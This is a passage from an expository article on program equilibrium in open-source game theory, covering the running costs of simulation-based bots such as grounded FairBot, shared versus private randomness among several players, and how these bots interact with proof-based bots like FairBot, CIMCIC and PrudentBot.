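The compiler has to recognise the opponent, and an extra space or rewritten code can prevent this. If the compiler fails to recognise an opponent, the program runs the ordinary simulation, which takes longer but keeps the benefit of cooperation that CliqueBot would lose entirely.

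Filan remarked that such a compiler still checks for some proofs. Oesterheld agreed but said this differs from a general proof search, because compilers look only for particular patterns that their designers built them to handle. With this shortcut, a simulation-based program uses proof only where it is easy and otherwise runs its opponent.

The objection also leaves out FairBot's proof search, which is far too long to carry out. Even with ε = 0.001, two grounded FairBots need only about a thousand calls to a three-line program, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

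The repetition matters more when the programs do something slow before they simulate each other. A run includes 1/ε programs on average, counting the one in the real match. If each were a language model that took ten seconds to reason before starting the next simulation, a run would take more than three minutes on average with ε = 0.05 and almost 17 minutes with ε = 0.01. A compiler could do little to shorten the run, because it has no short rule for predicting the model's output.

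### When each level slows down the next

The average of (1−ε)/ε measures running time only if a simulated program runs as fast as one run directly, which may not be true. A program can run another through an interpreter, which reads the other program's code and carries out its instructions one at a time, taking several steps of its own for each. If the simulated program also contains an interpreter, the next program runs inside two nested interpreters, and the delays multiply.

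Suppose each level slows execution by a factor c, and a program needs t seconds for its own work in the real match. The program at level n then needs cⁿt seconds, and the run reaches that level with probability (1−ε)ⁿ. The average running time is

t + c(1−ε)t + c²(1−ε)²t + … = t / (1 − c(1−ε)),

but only if c(1−ε) is below 1. Otherwise the terms don't shrink, and the average is infinite. With ε = 0.05 and no slowdown, the average is 20t. A slowdown of 5% per level raises it to 400t, and a slowdown of 6% makes it infinite.

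The program still halts with probability 1, because each coin toss has the same chance of ending the chain as before. Its average running time is infinite because the time a run takes grows faster with the length of the chain than the probability of such a long chain shrinks. Cooper and colleagues prove that when ε is small, their later programs, which can handle more players, also halt with probability 1 but take infinite time on average. This happens because each level starts several simulations, so the number of simulations multiplies even if each one runs at full speed.

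A larger ε shortens the simulation on average, but the equilibrium condition requires ε to be at most 1/2. The average running time is finite only if ε is greater than 1 − 1/c, so no ε satisfies both conditions if each level takes at least twice as long as the one above. Simple interpreters often slow a program down by a factor of ten or more. With c = 10 and ε = 0.05, more than a third of runs would reach level 19, where a single step takes as long as 10¹⁹ steps in the real match, or over 300 years at a billion steps per second.

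A time limit keeps the running time finite but cuts off the longer runs. If c = 2 and the limit is about a billion times what a program's own work requires, the chain can be roughly 30 levels deep. With ε = 0.05, about a fifth of runs would go deeper than that and count as defections.

The players can avoid the problem if both programs run on the same interpreter. The Python version of grounded FairBot calls its opponent as an ordinary function, so one interpreter runs the programs at every level and c is 1. If the players write in different languages, each program might have to include an interpreter for the other's language, and the delays would multiply again. The organisers of the game could prevent this by providing a command that runs any submitted program directly.

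Direct calls still use memory, because the computer usually keeps a record of each call until it finishes. By default, Python stops a program after about 1,000 nested calls. This limit rarely matters with ε = 0.01, but with ε = 0.001 it would interrupt about 37% of runs. Grounded FairBot can avoid the limit in a language such as Scheme, which Oesterheld used for one version. The program returns its opponent's move unchanged, so it has nothing left to do after making the call, and Scheme discards the record. A program with a different reply rule has to keep the record, because it must still compute its reply after the simulation returns a move.

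## How does the cost of simulation grow with more players and longer memory?

In a two-player match, each grounded FairBot starts at most one simulation, so the chain of simulations eventually ends when one program randomly stops. With three players, the obvious extension cooperates without simulating with probability ε and otherwise simulates both opponents. Each program starts 2−2ε new simulations on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.05, the average number of simulations is 1.9 at the first level, 3.6 at the second and about 613 at the tenth.

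This process may never end. Let h be the probability that a program halts. It stops at once with probability ε, and otherwise halts only if both of its simulations do, so

h = ε + (1−ε)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1−ε). Cooper and colleagues show that h can't exceed the smaller one when ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.05, the program therefore halts in only one match in 19. If ε is above 1/2, the average running time is finite, but the program ignores its opponents more than half the time. More players require a larger ε. By the same reasoning, ten programs that each simulate all nine others halt reliably only if ε is at least 8/9.

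### Simulating one opponent at random

A program could avoid the branching by simulating only one randomly chosen opponent. This works in some games, such as a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 point to everybody, including itself, and each defector keeps 2 points. Each program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies a randomly chosen opponent. Cooper and colleagues show that this is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3. Players don't need to know who defected first, because defecting punishes everyone else equally.

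They designed another game in which the players do need to know. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Player 1 can cooperate, which has no effect, or punish one of the others by taking 3 points from that player and giving them to the other. If player 2 defects, these are some of the possible results:

| Response to player 2's defection | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
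|---|---|---|---|
| (Nobody defects) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nobody punishes | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Only player 1 punishes player 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Only player 3 punishes, by defecting | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Players 1 and 3 both punish player 2 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Player 3 defects and player 1 punishes player 3 | 0 | 11 | 5 |

Only joint punishment brings player 2's payoff below 6. But if player 1 simulates player 3 and sees it defect, player 3 may have started the defection or may be punishing player 2.

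Suppose player 2 always defects, player 3 nearly always copies player 2, and player 1 simulates each of them half the time and punishes whichever one it simulated. Player 1's punishments then cancel out, and player 2 earns about 8 on average. Simulating player 2 more often would help, but Cooper and colleagues calculate that the probability of simulating player 2 would have to exceed the probability of simulating player 3 by at least 2/3. Deterring player 3 requires the reverse, so player 1 can't deter both this way. Always punishing the same player also fails, as does punishing the player that wasn't simulated.

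### A shared list of random numbers

Cooper and colleagues' solution is to make all the simulations stop together. They treat random numbers as an input that a program can pass on. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, written r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, as well as a private list. Their program, the correlated εGroundedπBot, works like this:

```
CorrelatedGroundedπBot(other programs, shared list, private list):
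    T = position of the first number in the shared list below ε
    for t = 1 to T:
        for each player j, including me:
            run j's program on the shared list
                with its first T+1−t numbers removed
            record the result as j's move in round t
    return π's reply to all the recorded moves
```

The first line sets T, the number of earlier rounds to simulate. Positions start at 0, so if r₀ is below ε, T = 0, the loops do nothing, and π returns its opening move.

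Otherwise the outer loop builds a history one round at a time. If ε = 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.03, then T = 3. For t = 1, the program removes the first three numbers and runs every player's program on the list that starts at 0.03. Each simulated program has T = 0 and plays its opening move. For t = 2, the list starts at 0.88, so the simulated programs have T = 1 and respond to round 1. For t = 3, the list starts at 0.31, so they have T = 2 and respond to rounds 1 and 2. The real match is then round 4.

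The last line gives π the moves of every player in every earlier round, including the program's own. The strategy can therefore be win-stay, lose-switch or one that defects forever after any defection, neither of which the two-player program can use. A simulated program can't determine how many numbers are missing from the front of its list, so it can't cooperate only when simulated.

If a simulated program reads its private list, the command that runs the simulations returns a special symbol instead of a move, and π can punish this as it would a defection.

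Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs halt against each other with probability 1, even if each uses a different positive ε. Every simulation removes at least one number from the list, so no chain of simulations can go past the first number below the smallest ε. They assume that comparing a number with ε takes no time, although a real number can have infinitely many digits. The programs also halt if one player submits a different program, provided that it meets conditions such as not simulating itself and having a limit on how many numbers it removes from the list in any one simulation.

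They also prove a folk theorem. If players could reach certain payoffs by coordinating through a shared random signal, and those payoffs give each player strictly more than their punishment payoff, then for some common ε, correlated εGroundedπBots have an equilibrium with exactly those payoffs. The programs play an agreed sequence of moves and punish the first player to depart from it.

In the punishment game, players 2 and 3 cooperate until someone defects and then defect, while player 1 punishes whoever defected first. If player 2 always defects, it earns 11 when T = 0, because the others have no history to react to, and 5 otherwise. Its average payoff is 5 + 6ε, which is at most 6 when ε ≤ 1/6.

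### How many simulations the algorithm runs

Halting with probability 1 doesn't make the program fast. Suppose n programs use the same ε, and let N(T) be the number of program runs, counting the one in the real match. The program runs all n programs once for each earlier round, and those runs have T values from 0 to T−1, so

N(T) = 1 + n × (N(0) + N(1) + … + N(T−1)).

Everything on the right except the last term, n × N(T−1), adds up to N(T−1). Each extra round therefore multiplies the total by n+1, and since N(0) = 1,

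N(T) = (n+1)ᵀ.

With three players and T = 10, the formula gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 runs. This formula is calculated from the algorithm. Cooper and colleagues prove only that the number of calls at least doubles with each step, and they note that it grows by a factor of at least n at each level of simulation.

To get the average, weight each total by the probability ε(1−ε)ᵀ of that value of T. The sum is finite only if (n+1)(1−ε) is below 1, which means that ε must be greater than n/(n+1). It then equals

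ε / (1 − (n+1)(1−ε)).

With three players, the average running time is finite only if ε is above 3/4, but the punishment game requires ε to be at most 1/6. Cooper and colleagues prove that the average running time is infinite if at least two programs have ε below 1/2. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since by the calculation above, three programs with ε = 0.6 also take infinite time on average.

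Even ordinary matches are slow, although rare events alone can make an average infinite. With ε = 0.05, T is at least 19 in about 38% of matches. A three-player match with T = 19 needs about 275 billion runs, which take about three days at a million runs per second.

Nearly all these runs are repeats. When every program has the same shared list, running a given player's program from a given position always gives the same result, so one run is enough. A program can store each result in a table and look it up later, a technique called memoization. With n programs and T starting positions, at most nT simulations are distinct, as Cooper and colleagues' proof also states. For three players and T = 10, that is at most 30.

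The order of the loop suits this method because round 1 needs no further simulations, and by round t the table already holds every move from the earlier rounds.

Longer memory makes the repetition worse but adds almost no new simulations. The following figures are calculations for three players with T = 10, comparing the full algorithm with versions that look back only one round:

| What the program remembers | Runs without storage, including the real one | Distinct simulations | Average runs without storage are finite if |
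|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents' last moves | 2,047 | 29 | ε > 1/2 |
| Everyone's last move, including its own | 88,573 | 30 | ε > 2/3 |
| Every move in every round | 1,048,576 | 30 | ε > 3/4 |

With storage, the average number of distinct simulations is at most n(1−ε)/ε, or 57 for three players with ε = 0.05. This bound grows in proportion to the number of players and, as with two players, roughly in proportion to 1/ε. Remembering more moves still adds some time, because π has a longer history to process in each later round. If π's work is proportional to the number of rounds, Cooper and colleagues' bound on the total running time is proportional to 1/ε² for small ε, so halving ε could make a match take about four times as long. They also prove that the average running time is finite and polynomial in 1/ε whenever π runs in polynomial time.

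All the nested simulations must share one table, because the repeats occur in different branches of the tree. The organisers could build the table into the command that runs submitted programs. A program that simulated its opponents through its own interpreter would bypass the table and repeat the work.

### When each program has its own random numbers

Without a shared list, each program can run the same algorithm with its own private list and pass that list to the programs it simulates. Cooper and colleagues call this version the uncorrelated εGroundedπBot. Its halting and running-time results are essentially the same as with a shared list, but each program builds up a different history.

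Oesterheld explained the consequences to Filan using an example in which two programs play with a third player, Alice. One program simulates a match in which Alice defects and the other two punish her together, while the other program simulates a match in which everyone cooperates. In the real match, the first program punishes Alice and the second cooperates, so the punishment has no effect because it needs both of them.

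Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can also defect and take 14. If several defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate's third option is to hire a lawyer. If two pirates do this, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but a lone lawyer can't stop a defector.

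With a shared list, both victims find the same defection and hire lawyers together. A pirate who always defects earns 14ε + 9(1−ε), which is at most 10 when ε ≤ 1/5.

With private lists, pirate 1 can defect only some of the time. Its program checks the number just after the first one below ε and defects if that number is below q. No simulation removes this number, so within any one history pirate 1 either defects in every round or never does. Looking back further therefore doesn't improve the other pirates' chance of catching it. Each independently catches pirate 1 with probability at most q, so both hire lawyers with probability at most q². If q is 1%, pirate 1 defects in one match in 100, but both other pirates hire lawyers in at most one match in 10,000.

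The others might also punish pirate 1 by defecting, but with q = 3/4, it profits whether they defect or respond with lawyers. If they respond with lawyers, everyone gets 9 with probability 9/16. The rest of the time, pirate 1 gets 14 with probability 3/4 and 10 with probability 1/4, or 13 on average. Its overall average is then 10.75. If they defect, it averages about 10.66. Both averages are above 10, so the pirates can't sustain full cooperation with these programs.

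Private lists cause no such difficulty in games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move. Two punishments then hurt just as much on average whether or not they occur together. The punishment game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs are both of this kind, so players in the punishment game can still sustain cooperation if ε is at most 1/6. Cooper and colleagues prove that in all such games, uncorrelated programs can reach any payoffs that the players can get by randomising independently, provided each player gets strictly more than their punishment payoff.

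In other games, problems can arise even with two players. In one example, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles it to $6, and player 2 can keep all of it or return $4. Suppose player 2 is greedy with probability q, and player 1 independently predicts greed and keeps the $3 with the same probability. Player 2 then earns 2 + 2q − 4q² on average, which is more than the $2 from always being fair if q is between 0 and 1/2.

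A different simulation-based program solves this game. Player 2 submits a program that is always fair and simulates nobody. Player 1 simulates it twice with independent random numbers and sends the money only if it is fair both times. If player 2 is instead greedy with probability q, it earns 2 − 6q² + 4q³ on average, which is never more than the 2 it earns by always being fair. Taking two samples causes no branching here because player 2's program starts no simulations of its own.

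### Why better simulation programs can't close the gap

Extra samples don't solve the pirates' problem. Cooper and colleagues prove this for all programs that have no shared random source and use their opponents only by running them. These programs may run their opponents only on each other or on programs that follow the same rule, since otherwise a simulation could pass on information about an opponent's text. The proof also doesn't cover programs that punish by never halting.

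The depth of a program's run is the length of the longest chain of simulations it starts. A pirate can submit a program that works out the depth its original program would have had and defects only if that depth is at least some number d. Another program can notice this only if its own depth is at least d+1, because every run it simulates has a smaller depth than its own.

Suppose the pirates have an equilibrium in which all three cooperate, and let d be the largest number such that pirate 1's depth is at least d with probability 3/4 or more. If pirate 1 instead defects whenever its depth is at least d, the others can't deter it by defecting in return, because it still averages at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. They must therefore hire lawyers.

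Let a be the probability that pirate 1 defects and b the probability that pirate 2 notices. Even if pirate 3 always notices, pirate 1 gains 4 when it defects and pirate 2 doesn't notice, and loses 1 when pirate 2 notices. To deter pirate 1, we need 4a(1−b) ≤ b, so b must be at least 4a/(4a+1). Since a is at least 3/4, b must also be at least 3/4.

Pirate 2's depth is therefore at least d+1 with probability 3/4 or more. By the same argument, pirate 1's depth is then at least d+2 with probability 3/4 or more. But d was the largest number with this property for pirate 1, so no such equilibrium exists.

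Programs that compare code can reach this outcome because both victims read the same altered text and know for certain that pirate 1 has deviated. Without shared randomness, simulation-based programs therefore can't reach every payoff covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which payoffs these programs can reach.

### What the players have to agree on

The shared list makes joint punishment possible, but players who write their programs separately may not choose the same list. Filan pointed out that the world has many public sources of randomness, and that players would also have to turn their chosen source into time steps in the same way. Oesterheld agreed that the new programs have this drawback, unlike the original two-player version.

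Different values of ε are the less serious problem. Suppose one program uses 0.05, another uses 0.01, and the next number is 0.03. The first plays its opening move while the second keeps simulating, so they are in different rounds. Both still halt, and if both cooperate until someone defects, they cooperate with each other. But two programs designed to alternate between outcomes could end up at different points in the alternation. The match also no longer corresponds to a repeated game with a single stopping probability, so the proof of the folk theorem doesn't apply.

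If the players use different random sources, their moves in the real match are no longer correlated. The programs still halt as usual, because each program's simulations all use that program's own list. Oesterheld first told Filan that the programs would halt where both lists had a stopping number, but corrected this in a note to the transcript. Losing the correlation does little harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, but the pirates no longer cooperate fully.

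The players also need a common rule about private randomness. Filan thought it would be hard to coordinate on punishing players for using their own random numbers. Oesterheld called this a reasonable point and suggested tolerating private randomness where it does no harm. Private randomness would be more suspicious in a game where a thief picks one of 20 resources at random and the others can stop the theft only by guarding the right one.

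The players can create a shared list without relying on an outside source. In Cooper and colleagues' proposal, each player's program includes a random string of k bits, called a seed. The programs combine the seeds by setting each bit to 1 if an odd number of seeds have a 1 in that position, then use the result to generate the list. If at least one player chooses their seed uniformly at random, the others can't influence the combined seed.

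However, k bits allow only 2ᵏ different lists, so one of them has the largest T. A program that recognised this full list could safely defect, because any program simulating it would need a larger T, so the match must be real. The countdown program has the same weakness, but here it is much harder to exploit. With k = 128, a player would have to search about 3 × 10³⁸ seeds to be sure of finding the list. Cooper and colleagues expect the possible gain to shrink to zero as k grows, but they leave the details to future work.

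## Do simulating and proving programs cooperate with each other, and what does each give up?

Players who write their programs separately may not choose the same method. One might submit a program that searches for proofs, and the other a grounded FairBot. Oesterheld showed in his 2022 note that such programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He says this is because playing against grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of yourself. Grounded FairBot does whatever you do, unless its coin toss makes it cooperate outright.

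### The simplest mixed pair

The easiest case is grounded FairBot against CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, so does my opponent". Let A be "CIMCIC cooperates with grounded FairBot" and B be "grounded FairBot cooperates with CIMCIC". CIMCIC needs a proof of A → B:

1. Assume A.
2. If the coin toss tells grounded FairBot to cooperate outright, it returns C.
3. Otherwise it runs CIMCIC on grounded FairBot's code. CIMCIC gets the same input as in the real match, so by A it returns C, and grounded FairBot copies that move.
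4. Grounded FairBot returns C in both cases, so A → B.

CIMCIC finds this proof and cooperates, which makes A true. B follows, so both programs cooperate.

The proof uses only grounded FairBot's few lines of code and doesn't need Löb's theorem or a sentence that refers to itself. CIMCIC's proof budget therefore only has to cover a few steps about that code, plus the characters needed to write out the budget itself.

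### FairBot against grounded FairBot

FairBot has to prove B itself, so this pair does need Löb's theorem. Now let A be "FairBot cooperates with grounded FairBot" and B be "grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot":

```
(1)  □B → A      from FairBot's code
(2)  A → B       from grounded FairBot's code
(3)  □B → B      from (1) and (2)
(4)  B           from (3), by Löb's theorem
```

Since B has a proof, FairBot cooperates, and grounded FairBot does too.

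Oesterheld assumes unlimited proof searches and says that a limit on proof length matters little for his purpose. The same argument works with a limit of k characters, because FairBot_k cooperates whenever B has a proof within that limit. This is the premise of the bounded Löb theorem, so the two programs cooperate once k is above some threshold, which nobody has calculated. Below the threshold, FairBot_k defects and grounded FairBot copies it, except with probability ε.

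CIMCIC and FairBot make the same decisions when their searches are unlimited, but with small budgets CIMCIC may cooperate with grounded FairBot when FairBot would still defect. This is because any proof of B becomes a proof of A → B with one more line, while the four-step proof of A → B does not prove B.

### Proving things about a coin toss

These proofs treat "grounded FairBot cooperates" as an ordinary statement, although the program makes random choices. Oesterheld can do this because the program takes its random bits as input, so it is deterministic once those bits are fixed.

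The proving program has to show that grounded FairBot returns C for every possible string. It can do this without calculating a probability, by considering two cases. If ε is 1/16, for example, the cases are strings that begin with four zeros and strings that don't. Some other facts about grounded FairBot are harder to prove, such as that it halts with probability 1 against a copy of itself, but none of the mixed pairs requires them.

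### Who does the computing

FairBot never runs its opponent, so grounded FairBot runs at most one simulation when playing against it. That simulation includes FairBot's entire proof search, so grounded FairBot has to do as much searching as FairBot unless it cooperates without simulating.

A player who submits a simulating program avoids the proof search only if the opponent avoids it too. Under a time limit, neither program would finish, except that grounded FairBot would still cooperate with probability ε. The proving player can prevent the timeout by submitting a suggested proof, as long as the rules also pass the suggestion to simulated copies of the program. Both programs then only have to check the proof. The organisers could also store the result of the first search so that the simulation doesn't repeat it.

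### PrudentBot

FairBot, CIMCIC and grounded FairBot all cooperate with CooperateBot, and so earn 2 when they could have earned 3. CliqueBot takes the 3, but it also defects against all of these programs. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit CooperateBot without losing FairBot's ability to cooperate:

```
PrudentBot(opponent's code):
    if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
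        and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic (PA) with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails PrudentBot's second test, and PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate with it.

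FairBot passes the second test only because PrudentBot runs this test in the stronger system. FairBot defects against DefectBot because its proof search fails, and proving that it fails requires assuming that PA is consistent. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it, and the usual argument from Löb's theorem shows that both cooperate. The same reasoning applies to two PrudentBots. If PrudentBot ran both tests in PA, it would defect against its own copy.

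PA+1 isn't strong enough for every opponent. If a FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA, PrudentBot can't prove that it defects against DefectBot without the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. PrudentBot therefore defects, and the FairBot then defects too. The discussion under *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant of FairBot that causes this problem. Barasz and colleagues point out that PrudentBot can safely use a much stronger system for its second test, which lets it cooperate with more programs. Filan noted that the other player faces a corresponding risk, because a program that uses too strong a system may be too hard to prove things about.

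### PrudentBot against grounded FairBot

Grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so there is no proof that it always defects against DefectBot. The original PrudentBot's second test requires such a proof, so PrudentBot defects against grounded FairBot. Oesterheld changed the test to require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1−ε, the two programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε.

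Suppose ε is 1/16 and θ is 0.9. Of the 16 possible combinations of the first four bits, 15 make grounded FairBot run DefectBot and copy its defection. Proving this for each of the 15 shows that grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability at least 15/16, or about 0.94, which is above θ. But the player who submits PrudentBot must choose θ without knowing which ε the opponent will use.

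PrudentBot's second test is to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. For grounded FairBot, this proof doesn't need PA+1, because grounded FairBot defects after running DefectBot, not after a failed proof search. The proof also has a fixed length, so the bounded Löb theorem gives cooperation between a bounded PrudentBot and grounded FairBot for large k. The test is harder against FairBot or another copy of PrudentBot, because the bounded PrudentBot must then prove that a search failed.

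Oesterheld concludes that any two of the four programs (FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and grounded FairBot) form a program equilibrium if θ is at most 1−ε and ε is within the limit for two grounded FairBots.

### Asking "would you cooperate if I defected?"

PrudentBot's test is indirect. An opponent's response to DefectBot isn't necessarily its response to PrudentBot if PrudentBot defected. In the interview with Filan, the two discussed a program that asks the question directly by first trying to prove "if I defect, the opponent cooperates". With CIMCIC's test as the next step, it looks like this:

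```
if there is a proof of "if I defect, the opponent cooperates": return D
if there is a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates": return C
otherwise: return D
```

Oesterheld at first thought this might just work, but then worried that the program couldn't prove that its copy's first search fails. The method of numbered worlds that Barasz and colleagues use for modal agents gives the outcome for unlimited searches in PA, with this program's move first:

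| World | Against CooperateBot | Against a copy | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D, C | D, D | D, C |
| 1 | D, C | C, C | D, D |
| 2 | D, C | C, C | C, D |
| 3 and above | D, C | C, C | D, D |

The program exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with its copy. "If I defect, you cooperate" is logically equivalent to "if you defect, I cooperate", so the copies' first searches either both succeed or both fail, and neither copy has to prove which. But to prove that the program cooperates, FairBot must first prove that the program's first search fails. PA can't prove that it fails, so FairBot and the program both defect.

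*Yet More Modal Combat*, a forum post, proposes another program that considers only its own match. It defects if a weak proof system proves that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates if a stronger system proves it. The program exploits CooperateBot, because the weak system can prove that CooperateBot cooperates. A commenter pointed out that if the weak system is PA, this program and an ordinary FairBot defect against each other, again because FairBot can't prove that the program's first search fails.

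Both results fit Barasz and colleagues' theorem about modal agents, since neither program checks how its opponent treats other programs. The post also suggests using one proof system with two budgets, the larger being enough to check every string that fits in the smaller. But the smaller budget has to fit a proof that CooperateBot cooperates, and a budget that size allows far too many strings to check.

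### Why simulation can't ask the same question

A proof can start from the assumption "I defect", whether or not the program actually will, but a simulation has to give the opponent an actual program to respond to. Grounded FairBot can give the opponent its own code or DefectBot's, but the simulation then shows only how the opponent responds to that program. Filan said he didn't know how to specify "a version of me that defects".

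A program in a program game makes only one move, so it cannot defect once and see whether the opponent reacts, as a player in a repeated game can.

A simulating program could still copy PrudentBot's test. It would cooperate with probability ε, and otherwise run the opponent against DefectBot. If the opponent cooperated with DefectBot, the program would defect. If not, the program would run the opponent against itself and copy the opponent's move. The extra run doesn't make the simulations multiply, because DefectBot never simulates anything.

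However, the coin toss makes the test unreliable when the program meets a copy of itself. The copy cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so each program in the chain may mistake the next one for a CooperateBot. Such a mistake is nearly as likely as an outright stop, so two copies cooperate with probability 1/(2−ε), or about half the time. Running the test three times, and defecting only if the opponent cooperates in all three, raises this to about 99.8% for ε = 0.05. Against FairBot, each test would be impractically slow, because FairBot has to exhaust its proof budget before it defects against DefectBot.

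An opponent can also recognise the test, as with the CooperateBot test in *A failed solution to open-source game theory*. For example, a program that cooperates with every program except DefectBot would pass the test above. The tester would miss a chance to exploit that program, but the program couldn't use the test to exploit the tester, because the tester still copies the opponent's move against the tester's own code.

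Oesterheld suggested to Filan that grounded FairBot could defect against any opponent that never reads the other program's code, though he found such additions unsatisfying. A CooperateBot that reads the code and ignores it would avoid triggering this rule.

Filan mentioned that a program could change its opponent's memory while the opponent runs. If the opponent stores the result of its simulation at a known location, the program could replace the C there with a D and see what the opponent does. He called this "very hacky" and wasn't convinced that this was the right question to ask.

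Another approach is to change the rules so that programs can run each other but can't read each other's code. Oesterheld pointed out that you could then replace every call to your program with a chosen move, such as D. This makes the question well defined for opponents that simulate. But such rules exclude proof-based programs, which need to read the code. Even if they were allowed to read it, the replacement wouldn't work on them, because they never call your program.

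### Is it wise to exploit CooperateBot?

Barasz and colleagues argue for exploiting CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and risk infecting your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot. Nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating. Much of what people deal with likewise does them some good whatever they do.

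Critch and colleagues add an argument about populations. PrudentBots might drive CooperateBots out of existence, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. The standard payoffs show why. Suppose programs meet at random, a fraction c of them are CooperateBots, a fraction d are DefectBots, and the rest are FairBots or PrudentBots. The averages per match are:

- 1 + 2c for DefectBot
- 2 − d for FairBot
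- 2 + c − d for PrudentBot

If DefectBots are rare, they earn more than FairBots when CooperateBots make up more than half the population. PrudentBots earn more than DefectBots as long as the population includes any FairBots or PrudentBots.

Oesterheld argues against exploiting CooperateBot because a program that sees CooperateBot may be inside another program's simulation. In the interview with Filan, he described a player who chooses at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot. The second cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, the third only if its opponent cooperates with the second, and so on. When the second program simulates your program against CooperateBot, your program gets the same input as in a real match against CooperateBot.

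Suppose the player submits CooperateBot with probability 10%, the second program with probability 9%, and later ones the rest of the time. If your program defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with all the others, it gains 1 point in 10% of matches and loses 2 points in another 9%, where the second program defects against it. It averages 1.92 points, compared with 2 if it cooperates with everything on the list.

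Barasz and colleagues knew that an opponent could punish a program for how it treats others. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They thought we shouldn't expect to meet such a program naturally. That seems right for TrollBot, but a player has a reason to submit programs that check whether the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, because Oesterheld's list makes cooperation the opponent's best response.

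Whether exploitation is worthwhile therefore depends on who wrote the opponent. Oesterheld thought that an author who has published on program equilibrium probably has some scheme in mind when submitting a CooperateBot, while a beginner has probably made a mistake. In an ordinary tournament, he would mostly try to exploit CooperateBots. Filan objected that first checking whether the opponent was designed strategically would make a program more complicated and harder to prove things about, and that different authors might write the check differently.

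### What each program gives up

Cooper and colleagues consider it an advantage of simulation that it treats two programs alike if they act alike, even if their code differs. A bounded FairBot may cooperate with one and defect against the other if only one has a short enough proof of cooperation.

The table assumes that the proof systems prove only true statements and that the programs have enough time to finish:

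| Program | Can a defector exploit it? | Against CooperateBot | Tolerance of rewritten code | What it needs from the opponent's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | No | Defects, earns 3 | None | An exact match with its own text |
| FairBot | No | Cooperates, earns 2 | Any change that leaves a short enough proof | A proof of cooperation within the budget |
| CIMCIC | No | Cooperates, earns 2 | Any change that leaves a short enough proof | A proof within the budget that its own cooperation implies the opponent's |
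| PrudentBot | No | Defects, earns 3 | Any change that leaves both proofs short enough | A proof of cooperation and a proof of how the opponent treats DefectBot |
| Grounded FairBot | Yes, with probability ε | Cooperates, earns 2 | Any change that leaves the behavior the same | Only that it runs and halts |

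## What changes when players pay for the computation they use?

CliqueBot needs far less computation than programs that search for proofs or simulate their opponents. It compares its opponent's code with its own character by character and stops at the first difference, so its running time is at most proportional to the length of its code. A computer can compare two 1,000-character files in about a microsecond. Tennenholtz credits John von Neumann with the underlying idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

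This quick comparison is enough for Tennenholtz's folk theorem, which covers all feasible payoffs that give each player at least their punishment payoff. As Cooper and colleagues state the theorem, payoffs are feasible if the players could produce them on average by randomising independently.

The players have to agree beforehand on both the exact text of their programs and an outcome, because the theorem allows many outcomes. With the standard payoffs, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates two-thirds of the time. The first player then averages 1.33 and the second 2.33. Both do better than the 1 from mutual defection, so suitable programs can make this lopsided outcome an equilibrium. But if each player writes a program for the split that favors them, the two programs treat each other as deviators.

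### Comparing a score instead of the text

Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied programs that never see each other's code. Each program receives a number that measures how different the two programs are and chooses its move from that number alone. A mediator who wants the players to cooperate might provide the number.

In the simplest example, each player picks a threshold, and their program cooperates if its score is no higher than that threshold. The score is the distance between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, the distance is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate.

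If one player lowers their threshold to 0.9, the distance becomes 0.1, so their program cooperates 80% of the time and the other player's cooperates 90%. With the standard payoffs, the first player still averages exactly 2. If mutual cooperation were worth 3 and defecting against a cooperator were worth 4, the same change would reduce the first player's average from 3 to 2.9.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For any outcome that gives each player more than their punishment payoff, some way of scoring differences makes it an equilibrium. The score in their proof is 0 if both players submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise. This is the same test CliqueBot uses, but the mediator runs it.

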